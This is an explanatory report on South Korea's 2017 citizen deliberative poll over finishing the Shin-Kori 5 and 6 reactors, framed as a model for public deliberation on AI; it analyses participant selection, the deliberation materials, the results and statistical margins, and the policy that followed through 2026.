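# South Korea's 2017 citizen deliberation on the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors as a model for deliberating on AI

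## What was decided in South Korea in 2017, and how did the citizens deliberate?

Shin-Kori 5 and 6 are nuclear reactors near Ulsan, a city on South Korea's south-east coast. In the summer of 2017, when the reactors were less than a third complete, the government of President Moon Jae-in halted construction for three months and asked a random sample of citizens whether to finish them. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, 471 citizens voted, and 59.5% of them wanted the reactors finished.

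The case interests people who design public deliberation on artificial intelligence because ordinary citizens faced difficulties that they would also face with AI policy. Experts disagreed, companies had already spent heavily, and technical knowledge alone could not settle how much risk the country should accept. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that has collected evidence on such exercises, sees a particular need for new ways of finding common ground on issues that involve values and trade-offs and require long-term solutions.

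### From campaign pledge to open question

South Korea's 24 power reactors supplied about a third of its electricity in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. Public unease about them had grown after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and again after an earthquake struck Gyeongju, a city near the reactors around Ulsan and Busan. An environmental group cited in The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) objected that Shin-Kori 5 and 6 were designed for earthquakes of up to magnitude 6.9, while the country could have one as strong as 7.5. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state utility building the reactors, replied that all its plants were earthquake-resistant and that it had surveyed the ground thoroughly.

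Moon was one of seven candidates in the May 2017 presidential election who signed a common policy for phasing out nuclear power. He also pledged to cancel Shin-Kori 5 and 6. On 19 June, at a ceremony to close the country's oldest reactor, Kori 1, he kept to the general policy of building no new reactors and limiting the life of existing ones to 40 years. But he promised only to reach a "social consensus" on Shin-Kori 5 and 6 soon.

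The change came because cancellation had become expensive. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, puts the project at 28.8% complete and describes a public split over the damage that cancellation would do to the local economy. World Nuclear News gives "about 30%", probably the same figure rounded. South Korea had by then spent $1.4 billion on the reactors, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation exercises. KHNP also expected to pay about 100 billion won ($88 million) to look after the equipment and the site during the three-month pause.

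At a meeting on 27 June, the cabinet decided to hold a public deliberation. (Participedia dates the meeting to 27 July, which cannot be right because the committee that ran the process first met on 24 July.) On 29 June the energy ministry asked KHNP to cooperate with a temporary halt, and the company suspended work in July.

### What a deliberative poll is

The government chose a method close to the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University devised. As the *Participatory Methods Toolkit* describes it, organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring a smaller group from that sample together to learn about the issue and discuss it, and then survey the group again to see how their views have changed. NIRA (2025), a Japanese policy institute, gives a group size of 250 to 500 people. It also notes that the deliberative poll is one of the few methods that meet the strictest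 definitions of a mini-public, a randomly chosen group of citizens who meet to deliberate.

Two other kinds of mini-public are easy to confuse with a deliberative poll. A citizens' jury, in the strict sense, is a small panel, usually of a dozen or two people, who agree on a joint verdict. A citizens' assembly is larger and usually meets over several weekends, and its members draft their own recommendations. In a deliberative poll, each participant instead fills in a questionnaire in private, and the outcome is a set of percentages. This makes the result easy to compare with an ordinary opinion poll, and participants face no pressure to agree in front of the group. But they can answer only what the organisers ask, so a compromise that isn't in the questionnaire is unlikely to emerge.

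The Korean press called the 2017 participants a citizens' jury, and the officials who prepared the process did too at first. On 27 July the committee said that it was running a deliberative survey, not a jury, and a week later it dropped "jury" from the participants' official title.

Fishkin made the case for his method to Korean readers that year in *Why deliberative polling?*, published in the Korea JoongAng Daily. In reply to the objection that a reactor is a matter for engineers, he argued that stopping one is also a political choice about values, and asked, "If technocrats were to decide by themselves, whose values would they use?" He also argued that the usual ways of asking the public work badly. Open meetings and online forums attract lobbyists and people who already feel strongly. An ordinary poll avoids that, but it reaches people who have had no reason to study the question, since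 one opinion among millions changes nothing. Some respondents make up an answer on the spot, as when many Americans gave pollsters their views on the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law that never existed. A deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public would think if it had good conditions for thinking.

Fishkin was specific about those conditions:

- An advisory group should vet the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.
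- Trained moderators should lead random groups of 12 to 15 people without teaching them anything.
- Experts from opposing camps should answer the groups' questions and give no speeches.
- The organisers should compare the few hundred participants with the full survey sample, on attitudes as well as on age and sex, and should preferably also interview a control group who did not deliberate.

The Japanese government had already held a deliberative poll in 2012 on its nuclear targets for 2030, in which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly (Matsui, 2020). That precedent gave little reason to expect that deliberation in South Korea would favour the reactors.

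### The committee and its mandate

A nine-member Public Deliberation Committee ran the process. Academic institutions nominated 17 candidates, and the government's preparatory task force consulted both the resumption side, which wanted the reactors finished, and the suspension side, which wanted them abandoned, about whom to exclude. The nine who remained were a chair, Kim Ji-hyung, and two members each from the humanities and social sciences, science and technology, survey statistics, and conflict management. Neither side had a seat on the committee, and both dealt with it through a liaison council. The Korea Atomic Industrial Forum and the Korean Nuclear Society represented the resumption side, and a coalition of civic groups represented the suspension side.

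The committee's legal basis was thin. According to *신고리 5,6호기 건설 중단부터 건설 재개 결정까지* (2017), a day-by-day chronology written from the point of view of supporters of resuming construction, the committee rested on Prime Minister's Directive No. 690 of 17 July, an administrative order rather than a statute. Under the directive, the committee existed only until the day it announced its results. Its advice did not bind the government, but it carried political weight because Moon had promised to respect whatever the committee recommended, as Aju Daily reported.

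The scope of the mandate was disputed from the start. In his closing statement as chair, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문*, Kim (2017) explained that the government had meant to take as given its policy of phasing out nuclear power by around 2080. The citizens were to consider only the two reactors, weighing safety against the progress of the work, the money already spent, the compensation due and the country's reserve of generating capacity. But the nuclear industry and the Korean Nuclear Society argued that the reactors should go ahead because the phase-out was a mistake, and the committee concluded that it could not exclude the wider policy from the deliberation. It therefore also asked participants whether the country should reduce, maintain or expand nuclear power. The side that wanted construction to resume did not welcome this added question. On 24 August the Industrial Forum had formally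 asked the committee to confine the issues, discussion topics and survey to Shin-Kori 5 and 6.

On 11 October, two days before the final meeting, the committee decided how it would use the vote to make its recommendation. If the gap between the two options exceeded the margin of sampling error, it would recommend the majority's choice. If the gap was smaller, the committee's nine appointed members would have a good deal of discretion over what to recommend, after considering how opinion had moved across the surveys and how it related to the other answers.

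### Choosing the participants

The committee surveyed people four times, timing the surveys to see how each stage of the process affected opinion.

| Survey | Date in 2017 | Who answered | What they had received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 August to 10 September | 20,006 people, by phone | Nothing |
| Second | 16 September | 478 people at the orientation | Nothing yet |
| Third | 13 October | Participants arriving for the final meeting | Sourcebook and online lectures |
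| Fourth | 15 October | 471 people | All of this and the three-day meeting |

For the phone survey, the committee divided South Koreans aged 19 and over into 160 groups, by 16 regions, two sexes and five age bands, and drew people at random within each group. *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (2017), the final report of the Public Deliberation Committee on Shin-Gori Nuclear Reactors No. 5 & 6, describes the procedure. The pollsters used mobile phones for nine calls in ten. They reached 39,919 people, 44% of those they tried. About half of these completed the interview, so a little over a fifth of the people drawn did so.

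The interviewers asked whether work on the reactors should stop or resume, and why. They also asked about the future of nuclear power, and whether the person would attend an orientation and a three-day meeting. One participant, who later wrote about the experience in Hankyoreh's *나는 신고리 5·6호기 공론조사 시민참여단입니다*, thought the call was an ordinary opinion poll and agreed to attend out of curiosity. About a week later, the participant learned in a second call that they had been selected.

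Roughly three in ten people, 5,981 in all, were willing to take part. People who volunteer a weekend to discuss nuclear power may well differ from people who don't, and the most damaging difference would be in their prior opinions. To guard against this, the committee sorted the volunteers into 30 groups by sex, age band and view of the reactors (resume, stop or undecided), and drew 500 people in proportion. After weighting, the participants' initial opinions were divided in the same way as those of the 20,006: 36.6% for resuming, 27.6% for stopping and 35.8% undecided.

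The design produced this match, so it isn't evidence that the participants resembled the public in other ways. The question on long-term nuclear policy is a better test because it played no part in the draw. In the phone survey, 39.2% of all respondents wanted less nuclear power, against 45.6% of those who became participants. Most of this gap arose because fewer of the participants had answered "don't know" (7.5%, against 16.8% of the full sample). Among people who gave a view, about 47% of all respondents and 49% of participants wanted less nuclear power.

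The second draw did not use region as a criterion. This mattered to people living beside the site, some of whom wanted the reactors for the jobs and money they would bring. The side favoring resumption asked the committee to include local residents. The committee refused to give them extra weight, saying this would damage the credibility of the result, and arranged separate meetings for them instead.

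Of the 500 people drawn, 478 came to the orientation on 16 September, split equally between men and women. Only seven of them were missing from the final count a month later, a very low dropout rate for a process that asked people to study at home for several weeks and then give up a weekend.

### The sourcebook and the lectures

Participants received their main reading, the sourcebook, by post on 28 September. It had four chapters and was about 70 pages long. The committee wrote the first two chapters, on the deliberation itself and on the science and history of nuclear power in Korea. Each side wrote one of the other two, making its own case. These two chapters appeared in reverse order in a random half of the copies, so that neither side always had the advantage of coming first.

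Producing this book took more than a month and nearly ended the deliberation. The two sides could not agree on the table of contents. The resumption side proposed five questions, beginning with whether nuclear power is economical, while the suspension side wanted to open with the background to the dispute and energy policy around the world. The committee imposed a common outline, and each side then read and criticised the other's draft. According to the Korean Nuclear Society (2017), when the sides could not agree on a fact, the rule was to print the opponent's objection as a note. The committee also asked a panel of experts to check the material, but they checked only numerical claims, which falls short of the vetting for balance and accuracy that Fishkin had asked for. In mid-September the suspension side paused its cooperation over the committee's handling of its text, and both sides later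 accused the committee of unfairness.

Partly because of this quarrel, the participants had only 15 days with the sourcebook, and Chuseok, the autumn harvest holiday, fell within them.

The online lectures followed the same adversarial pattern. After an introduction to the process, each side gave one lecture on each of four topics (safety, electricity supply and prices, effects on national industry, and the outlook for energy policy) and a closing argument, for 11 lectures in all. The committee released the first lectures on 21 September and the last on 7 October, eight days before the final vote, according to Kim and Yim's *Compensation to Local Residents* (2018). Participedia gives a participation rate of 92%. Participants could also send written questions to experts from both camps throughout the month, and the committee ran extra sessions for people who had trouble with the material.

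The committee also tried to involve people outside the sample, which deliberative polls had not usually done. It held public debates in Seoul, Busan, Ulsan and three other cities and put the minutes of its meetings online, and television stations broadcast arguments between academics. Participants could follow all of this at home, so their month of study was less controlled than a weekend in a conference hall, and nobody can separate the effect of the sourcebook from that of the news.

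### The three days in Cheonan

The final meeting took place from 13 to 15 October at a residential training centre in Cheonan, south of Seoul. The chronology's plan for the weekend lists about 650 people, including 53 moderators and 20 observers. On Friday evening, the participants filled in the third survey and met their discussion groups of nine or ten people.

Four sessions followed over the next two days. The first covered the general case for stopping or resuming, the second safety and the environment, the third the economics, and the fourth final positions. In each session the two sides gave presentations, the small groups talked for an hour, and everyone came back together for questions. The sides took turns speaking first. The suspension side opened the fourth session, so the resumption side spoke last before the vote.

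In the question periods, each small group agreed on one question for each side. The side that received a question had two minutes to answer, the other side had two minutes to rebut, and the first side then had one minute to reply. Moderators were to let the groups run their own discussions.

The roughly 50 groups could produce around 100 questions per session. On the Saturday, each session had about two hours left after the presentations and group discussion, including any breaks. That was enough for about two dozen five-minute exchanges, so the organisers must have merged or dropped most of the questions. The fourth session lasted only 90 minutes and left hardly any time for questions. The group discussions lasted an hour, which gave each of the nine or ten members six or seven minutes to speak. According to Participedia, many participants complained afterwards that this was too little and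 that their group had spent much of the hour wording its question.

The deliberation departed most clearly from Fishkin's model by giving advocates a prominent role. In his model, experts only answer the groups' questions. In Cheonan, the two sides opened every session with prepared presentations, which took 50 minutes on the Saturday morning. This had the advantage that participants heard each case from people who believed in it, but their judgments could also depend partly on how well the advocates performed.

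On the Sunday afternoon, right after the closing presentations, participants had 40 minutes to complete the fourth survey. The main question appeared twice, first with an option for undecided participants and later as a choice between resuming and stopping construction. Kim also described an item that partly made up for the weakness of percentages as advice. Participants had to imagine each outcome in turn and name the measures the losing side would then need. Most also wrote something in a blank space for measures that were not on the committee's list. Five days later the committee delivered its report to the government, and it disbanded the next day.

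## What did the citizens conclude, and how far can the result be trusted?

In the final vote, 59.5% of the participants chose to resume construction and 40.5% chose to stop it permanently. According to Participedia, 53.2% wanted to reduce the use of nuclear power in the long term, and 35.5% wanted to keep it at its present level. The rest wanted to expand it or gave no view.

Participants also rated the importance of various considerations from 1 to 7. Safety averaged 6.7, a stable electricity supply 6.33 and the environment 6.29. These averages are so close to the maximum that it is hard to tell from them how people weighed one consideration against another. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) compared the ratings with the votes. People who cared more about the stability and cost of supply tended to vote for resuming,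 and people who cared more about safety and the environment tended to vote for stopping. Ratings of electricity prices and of the effect on industry hardly differed between the two groups.

The participants also wrote down what the government should do after either outcome. Kim and Yim reduced these answers to keywords and counted them:

| Topic | Mentions if construction resumed | Mentions if construction stopped |
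|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 276 | 209 |
| Renewable energy | 116 | 152 |
| Policy and communication | 112 | 46 |
| Local residents, companies and land | 70 | 119 |
| Electricity supply | 35 | 88 |
| Other | 9 | 7 |

Nuclear power probably leads partly because the questionnaire listed eight measures, seven of them about nuclear power, just before the blank space.

### How opinion moved

In the phone survey, support for resuming construction led support for stopping it by 36.6% to 27.6%. Both sides gained support in each later survey, but the lead widened, and the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Most of the undecided made up their minds late. Of the 471 people who voted, 161 had been undecided in the phone survey. Kim and colleagues count about 130 undecided just before the final meeting and about 13 after it, so the weeks of study at home reduced the number by only about 30.

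The individual records don't support the conclusion that the undecided settled the matter. *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (주, 이 and 박, 2019), a Hanyang University evaluation of the process, reproduces the committee's count of who changed sides. Of the 161 undecided people, 81 ended up for resuming construction and 73 for stopping it, close to an even split. Another 23 people switched from stopping to resuming, and 10 switched the other way.

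These counts roughly account for resumption's final lead of 79 votes (275 to 196). Applying the phone survey's percentages to 471 people gives resumption a lead of about 42 votes at the start. The undecided added 8. Switchers added 26, because resumption gained a net 13 of them and each switch changed the lead by two votes. The total is 76, and weighting and the last few undecided people can explain the other three votes.

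More than half of the lead existed before anyone had read the sourcebook. Among people who gave a view in the initial phone survey, 57% favored resuming construction, only 2.5 points below the final figure. Deliberation changed many individual answers, but the split between the two sides stayed almost the same.

It is also doubtful that people changed their minds because they had learned something. By the fourth survey, 68.5% could answer at least six of eight factual questions about energy, which suggests they did learn. But a separate verification committee that audited the process found that changes of opinion were unrelated to gains in knowledge, and it saw no basis for attributing all of the change to deliberation. Eight questions are a crude test, and a person can reconsider how much risk is acceptable without learning a new fact. Still, a link between learning and opinion would have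 been good evidence that the method worked as intended.

They also found that opinion moved in nearly the same way across demographic groups. Ideology was the exception, with progressives moving in a progressive direction and conservatives in a conservative one.

### The margin of error

The committee reported a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. For a simple random sample of 471 people, 59.5% of whom choose one option, the 95% margin would be 1.96 × √(0.595 × 0.405 ÷ 471), or about 4.4 points. The committee's smaller figure is legitimate and results from how it chose the participants.

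The organizers fixed the panel's proportions by sex, age and initial view in advance, so random selection could not produce a panel with far too many opponents of the reactors. Chance still decided who was chosen from each group, but this matters less if members of a group tend to vote alike.

The counts of who changed sides allow a rough check of the committee's margin of error. About 6% of those who began in favour of resuming switched sides, as did about 17% of those who began in favour of stopping, while the undecided split almost evenly. The variance of a yes-or-no vote within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share voting yes, which gives about 0.05, 0.14 and 0.25 for the three groups. Weighted by the groups' shares in the phone survey, the average is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for a sample drawn without groups. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.15 ÷ 471), or 3.5 points, close to the committee's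 figure. A simple random sample would have needed about 710 people to be as precise.

Weighting is almost certainly also why 275 votes out of 471, or 58.4%, became 59.5%. 주 and colleagues report that the committee's estimates followed its sampling design. In such a design, each group counts in proportion to its share of the population, however many of its members turn up. The committee had drawn 500 people from 30 groups, fewer than 17 per group on average, and 29 of them did not take part. A few absences in one group were enough to make each remaining vote there count for slightly more. The correction of 1.1 percentage points did not change the outcome.

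The committee was less careful when it compared the 19-point gap with its margin of error of 3.6 points. That margin applies to each share separately. When one share rises, the other falls by the same amount, so the margin for the gap is twice as large, 7.2 points. By the committee's test, 52% to 48% would have counted as a clear win, although both figures are within 3.6 points of 50%. This didn't change the outcome, since 59.5% is about five standard errors above 50%.

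The margin of error matters more for the long-term question. It was at least 3.6 points, so although 53.2% favoured reducing nuclear power, support among the public could have been slightly under half. Reducing nuclear power was clearly more popular than keeping it at the same level, but the survey doesn't show that a majority of South Koreans would have favoured a reduction after deliberating.

### What the margin leaves out

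A margin of error accounts for chance variation in who is sampled, but not for bias from people refusing to take part, and here the great majority refused. The verification committee found that people willing to join differed from the rest in income, party preference and political leaning. It thought the organizing committee had simply assumed that these differences didn't bias the result, and it advised using the result as reference material rather than as a direct means of deciding.

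Volunteer bias seems unlikely to have reversed the result. About 30% of the phone respondents volunteered. If 59.5% of them would have favored resuming construction after deliberating, support among the other 70% would have had to be about 46% to produce a tie overall. The committee had matched the participants to all respondents on their initial view, so most of that difference of nearly 14 points would have had to come from the two groups reacting differently to the same deliberation. Among the participants, deliberation moved the balance by only a few points.

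Refusals at the phone stage are more worrying, because nobody knows what those people thought about the reactors. The committee paid respondents 5,000 won and called people back up to 14 times. Its response rate was more than three times that of an ordinary phone poll, but nearly four-fifths of the people it selected still never completed the interview. In opinion polls published at the time, the gap between the two sides was within the margin of error and smaller than in the committee's own phone survey.

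The deliberation also had no control group of the kind Fishkin recommends, which could have helped separate the programme's effect from that of the news.

### The half-built plant and the second question

Supporters of the phase-out argued that the question itself was unfair. The Dissolve's *nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* (2017), an essay by one of them, attributes the result largely to the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing with something because of money already spent. It gives the example of sitting through a bad film because the ticket cost 10,000 won. A conflict mediator whom 주 and colleagues interviewed agreed that the money already spent had made the economic case for resuming construction more persuasive.

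The criticism is partly right. The $1.4 billion already spent was gone either way and should not have counted. But a reactor that is 29% complete costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, and cancelling it means paying compensation. Both are future costs that belonged in the decision. In the public debate, however, nuclear industry officials repeatedly appealed to the money already spent, and most of the media passed the argument on without correcting it, according to the essay. Nobody can tell how many participants counted past spending, because it was not among the six considerations they rated.

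The same essay criticizes the question on long-term policy. It cites Ko Haksoo, a professor at Seoul National University, who warned of "extremeness aversion", the tendency to avoid the options at either end of a range. Someone reluctant to disappoint either side could vote for the reactors on one question and for less nuclear power on the other. According to the essay, most of the 471 chose this "contradictory" combination.

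The published totals don't support "most". Since 59.5% and 53.2% add up to 112.7%, the share of participants who chose both could be anywhere from 12.7% to 53.2%. The two choices are compatible, because a country can finish two reactors, build no more and close the old ones as they age. Isozaki infers from the survey answers that people wanted less nuclear power, judged that the country couldn't switch to other sources at once, and chose what seemed practical. That is plausible, but it would be hard to distinguish from a wish to please both sides.

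Other critics had the opposite complaint, that the main question left too little room for compromise. One critic quoted by 주 and colleagues argued that participants should have been able to attach conditions to their choice. This seems the better objection, because the vote could not show whether a participant would have accepted the reactors only with, say, stricter safety rules.

### Disputed facts

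On the day the sourcebook was made public, the Korean Nuclear Society complained in *원칙과 공정성을 지키지 못한 시민참여단 숙의자료 유감* (2017) that the suspension side had ignored most of its corrections. The suspension side had accepted two of the 19 objections to its chapter, printed five as notes, and left the other 12 passages unchanged, without comment. The Society was part of the resumption side and listed only the other side's errors.

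Its objections vary a lot in quality. One of the stronger ones concerns electricity prices in Japan after the country shut down its reactors. The suspension side said prices rose 4% for households and 16% for industry from 2010 to 2014, but it had converted them into dollars, and the exchange rate changed over that period. In yen, they rose 25% and 38%. A neutral editor should have caught this misleading comparison.

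The dispute over evacuation came from different assumptions. The suspension side wrote that clearing the area within 20 kilometres of the Kori plants would take more than 22 hours, assuming that 1.7 million people left in private cars without traffic control. The Society's figure was five and a half hours, for a much smaller zone with 158,000 people and controlled roads. The Society wanted the suspension side's passage deleted, but that would not have helped the participants, who needed to see both sets of assumptions side by side.

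The Society also wanted to remove quotations from Svetlana Alexievich's *Voices from Chernobyl*, a collection of testimony that it wrongly dismissed as a novel. The testimony does not prove anything about radiation doses.

These errors cannot explain the vote for the reactors, since they favoured the side that lost. They could have raised support for reducing nuclear power, which had a much smaller majority.

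The dispute continued in Cheonan, where, according to the verification committee, experts contradicted each other on cancer rates near nuclear plants and on whether the country would have enough electricity without more reactors. The suspension side later recalled that participants in the third session demanded to know who was right before going any further.

### Dependence on experts

Participants knew they had to rely on experts for most of what they heard. They rated the expert presentations and question periods as the most helpful part of the programme, at 5.8 out of 7, ahead of the sourcebook, the lectures and their own group discussions. Nuclear experts were also the only source of information they rated above 5 for trustworthiness, ahead of the operator, the civic groups, the government and the media.

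This gave the resumption side an advantage. Seven of its ten panellists were academics and three were from KHNP, and nearly all of them specialised in nuclear power. The suspension side's 12 panellists included six academics, and the others came from civic groups, political organisations, finance and the local community. The verification committee called the failure to correct this imbalance a serious error. A leading environmental campaigner also blamed her own side for arriving without a strategy against opponents who had rehearsed.

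The experts' credentials did not impress every participant. Two years later, one told 주 and colleagues that the resumption side's speakers were a poor choice because they had a stake in the reactors. A moderator remembered people who arrived worried that they knew too little, then saw gaps in the experts' answers and decided they were able to judge. *Public Deliberation on South Korean Nuclear Power Plants*, an article on the role of lay knowledge, concludes that the process both empowered and disempowered ordinary people.

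Kim and Yim infer that participants showed a recency bias, giving too much weight to what they had heard last. They were surprised by how often the written answers mentioned local residents, a subject that the lectures and sourcebook had hardly touched. In the last session, a speaker for the suspension side had described people living near the Wolseong plant who were asking to be moved.

The evidence that the speech influenced the written answers is weak. The speech was about the harm done by living beside a working reactor, but 71 of the 90 mentions of compensation for residents came under the heading of what to do if construction stopped, when the local community would lose the jobs and money it had expected. Participants could have thought of compensating residents for that loss without hearing the speech. Even if the speech did influence their answers, the side that gave it lost the vote.

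### Time to talk, and who was in the room

The committee calculated that each participant had spent at least 36 hours on the process, including nearly 11 in the sessions at Cheonan. However, the verification committee's analysis of who spoke in the small groups found that a few people did much of the talking and that moderators intervened too often. Participants tended to give short statements in turn and seldom answered one another.

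The participants themselves were happier, giving 6.0 on a 7-point scale to the exchange of views in their group and 5.9 to their own efforts to express an opinion. A participant and a moderator interviewed in 2019 both doubted that more time would have changed people's positions. The steady widening of the lead also doesn't suggest that a longer meeting would have reversed the result, though better discussion might have produced more useful advice on conditions and safeguards.

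Extra places for local residents could have changed the result more directly. The resumption side had asked for about 150 people from within five kilometres of the site, or 30% of a panel of 500. The committee had good reason to refuse if it wanted to learn what the whole country thought. But a national sample of that size may include nobody from the villages nearest the reactors, and a film with messages from residents is a poor substitute for having them on the panel. Kim and colleagues found no sign that people from regions with nuclear plants voted differently, but those regions extend far beyond five kilometres from the plants.

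Both camps accepted the outcome but complained about the process. The suspension side spoke of a "tilted playing field", while the resumption side regretted unverified data and limits on expert participation. Among the participants, 90.4% considered the process fair overall, and 95.8% of those who had voted to stop construction said they would respect the final result. These responses show that participants on the losing side felt properly treated, which is valuable in itself, but not that the information they received was accurate.

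### Japan's different answer

Japan's 2012 deliberative poll seems at first to have moved opinion the other way, against nuclear power. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, support for a future without nuclear power rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after the 285 participants received the briefing materials, and then to 46.7% after the discussions. Support for the most pro-nuclear of the three options, in which reactors would supply 20 to 25% of electricity, stayed at 13% throughout.

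But the Japanese participants, deliberating a year after Fukushima, were choosing a target for 2030, not deciding whether to abandon two particular reactors in mid-construction. Their question was closer to the Korean one on long-term policy. Matsui found in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* (2020) that support for phasing out nuclear power grew during the Korean process, as it had in Japan. Together, the two polls suggest that deliberation does not in itself push people towards or away from nuclear power, and that the choice put to them matters a great deal.

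The comparison can't show how much the Korean advocates influenced the vote, because the two exercises differed in several ways at once. Matsui also points out that the Japanese poll gave stakeholders no role, but its participants were also far less representative of the population, and the Japanese government was much less committed to it.

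## Did the government follow the advice, and did it last?

The committee's two main recommendations to the government, issued on 20 October 2017, were to finish the two reactors and to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power. Moon agreed within two days to finish the reactors, although this meant breaking a campaign pledge. He already wanted to reduce reliance on nuclear power, but that policy lasted only until the next president took office.

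### The reactors

On 22 October Moon announced that construction would resume. He asked the people who had supported his pledge to accept the recommendation, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. He also said that the government would allow no other new reactors and would aim to stop Wolsong 1, one of the country's oldest.

The suspension side grudgingly respected the result. In *President Moon gives up on nuclear phase-out*, Lee Heon-seok, head of the anti-nuclear group Energy Justice Action, wrote that people should respect the conclusion but not read it as acceptance of the reactors. He complained that researchers from government-funded institutes had argued for resumption while the government claimed to be neutral, and that the committee had found no legal basis for stopping them. Some activists blamed their own organisations for taking part,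 because this had made them appear to consent to the outcome.

The resumption side welcomed the decision on the reactors. But conservative politicians and nuclear academics said the committee had exceeded its mandate by recommending less nuclear power.

Although the vote settled what the government would do, opponents also kept up a lawsuit that Greenpeace and several hundred citizens had begun in 2016 against the reactors' construction licence. In February 2019 a Seoul court found that the regulator had broken the law in granting the licence, but refused to cancel it because stopping the work would do too much harm to the public interest.

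KHNP has since finished the first of the two reactors, now called Saeul 3, which started a sustained chain reaction on 12 April 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Korea's Saeul plant starts up*. KHNP planned to begin commercial operation in the second half of the year, but on 6 September it shut the reactor down during testing because of a steam leak in the turbine building, according to 정 (2026), *새울 3호기 시운전 중에 증기누설, 원자로 수동정지⋯안전 이상 없나*. The regulator found nothing unusual in the radiation readings. Saeul 4 was expected to follow in late 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *New Korean reactor cleared for start up*.

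The original dates were March 2021 and March 2022. The three-month pause explains very little of the delay, which was more than four years. Patel (2026), in *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation*, notes that the builders strengthened Saeul 3 during construction to meet newer safety requirements. That work may explain more of the delay.

### The phase-out

Two days after Moon's statement, his cabinet adopted a plan to cancel six proposed reactors and refuse life extensions, which would cut the number of reactors from 24 to 14 by 2038. This was in line with the citizens' second recommendation, but it is weak evidence that they influenced policy, because Moon had announced the same approach in June, before the committee existed. The participants had also said only that they wanted less nuclear power, not how much less or how soon.

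The plan also had a political weakness. Lee Heon-seok pointed out that four reactors were due to start up during Moon's term, so the number of reactors would begin to fall only under his successor.

That successor was Yoon Suk Yeol, who won the 2022 election promising to end the phase-out. He revived two of the cancelled reactors, Shin-Hanul 3 and 4, and planned for nuclear power to supply 34.6% of electricity by 2036. In February 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *South Korea*, a further plan added two more large reactors and 700 megawatts of small ones by 2038. Yoon held no new deliberation before changing course, but winning an election on that promise was a respectable reason to depart from five-year-old advice that only a narrow majority of a citizens' panel had supported.

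President Lee Jae-myung, elected in June 2025, supported running existing reactors for longer but doubted the case for new ones. In January 2026 his government nevertheless confirmed the two large reactors in the 2025 plan, after holding two public debates and commissioning ordinary opinion polls that found more than 60% in favour. In August it promised to decide by the end of the year whether to build more to power three large industrial projects, including a semiconductor cluster in the south-west, as reported in 서울신문's *신규 원전·LNG 발전소 건설 연내 확정… 지역별 산업요금제 하반기 '시동'* (2026).

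This time the government convened a citizens' panel to inform its next national electricity plan. 이데일리's *원전 확대냐 감축이냐…25일 국민 공개토론회 열린다* (2026) announced a public debate for 25 November, at which the two sides were expected to argue over demand from chip factories and AI data centres.

Two days before the debate, three experts who favoured expansion suspended their participation. According to 이데일리's *'원전 공론' 확대측 전문가 3인, 참여 중단 선언…25일 토론회 불참 예고* (2026), they objected that the survey would cover only nuclear power's share of electricity in 2040, and they refused to return unless it also covered 2050. Reactors take more than a decade to plan and build, so more new ones could be running by the later date. In 2017, by contrast, the pro-nuclear side had wanted a narrower question.

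Little remains of the 2017 phase-out. Moon had wanted reactors to close after 40 years, but in October 2026 the regulator approved ten more years of operation for Kori 3 and 4, according to 서울신문's *고리원전 3·4호기, 다시 돈다* (2026). Nuclear power supplied 31% of South Korea's electricity in 2025, close to its share in 2017.

Moon could carry out the first recommendation, to resume construction, with a single order, and every month of building made it harder to undo. The second, to reduce nuclear power, depended on several presidents in a row refusing to build more reactors or extend the lives of existing ones.

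### Whose decision was it?

Some of Moon's supporters thought he should never have asked citizens to deliberate on the reactors. The Dissolve's essay argues that a politician who wins office on a pledge should carry it out, as Barack Obama did with health insurance and Donald Trump did by leaving the Paris climate agreement. In its view, Moon avoided a responsibility voters had given him by passing the choice to 471 citizens. The essay also blames parliament and the parties, including Moon's, for standing by.

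There is a good reply to part of this. People vote for a whole programme, and Moon had won with 41% of the vote, so his victory couldn't show that most South Koreans wanted these two reactors cancelled. The deliberation put that question to people who had studied it. It also made an unwelcome answer easier to accept. If Moon had simply dropped the pledge, environmental groups would have had good reason to call it a surrender to the nuclear industry. After the vote, even Lee Heon-seok, who accused Moon of breaking a promise, thought the conclusion deserved respect.

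But the reply shows only that deliberation was useful to Moon, not why he offered voters in May to cancel the reactors and then offered a consultation in June. One activist told The Dissolve that campaigners had expected the process to justify stopping construction, so even his allies were unsure what he was doing. In his statement Moon thanked the committee for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people", although the decision was formally his. He could have met most of the objection by promising during the campaign to hold a deliberation.

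### Later deliberations

South Korean governments and the National Assembly used similar methods for other disputes in the following years, with mixed results.

| Subject | Participants | What they favoured | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit hospital on Jeju island, 2018 | 180 | Refusing a licence, by 58.9% to 38.9% | The governor granted a restricted licence |
| Spent nuclear fuel, 2019–2021 | About 550 nationally and 145 near the Wolsong plant | More storage at Wolsong (81.4% of the local panel) | KHNP built it |
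| Electoral reform, 2023 | 469 | More proportional seats (70%) | The number of proportional seats fell by one |
| Pensions, 2024 | 492 | Higher contributions and much higher benefits, by 56.0% to 42.6% | Parliament raised contributions as advised but benefits by much less |

The Jeju case is the closest to Shin-Kori, because participants also had to answer a yes-or-no question about a project on which an investor had already spent heavily. A Chinese developer had built what would have been South Korea's first for-profit hospital and needed only a licence to open it. Residents petitioned for a deliberation under a provincial ordinance, and the governor, Won Hee-ryong, said he would respect its result. Opposition to the hospital grew from 39.5% in the first survey to 58.9% in the last. In December 2018 Won licensed it anyway, for foreign patients only, and apologised for not following the advice.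 He cited the risk of having to compensate the investor. The hospital missed its legal deadline for opening, and the province withdrew the licence in April 2019.

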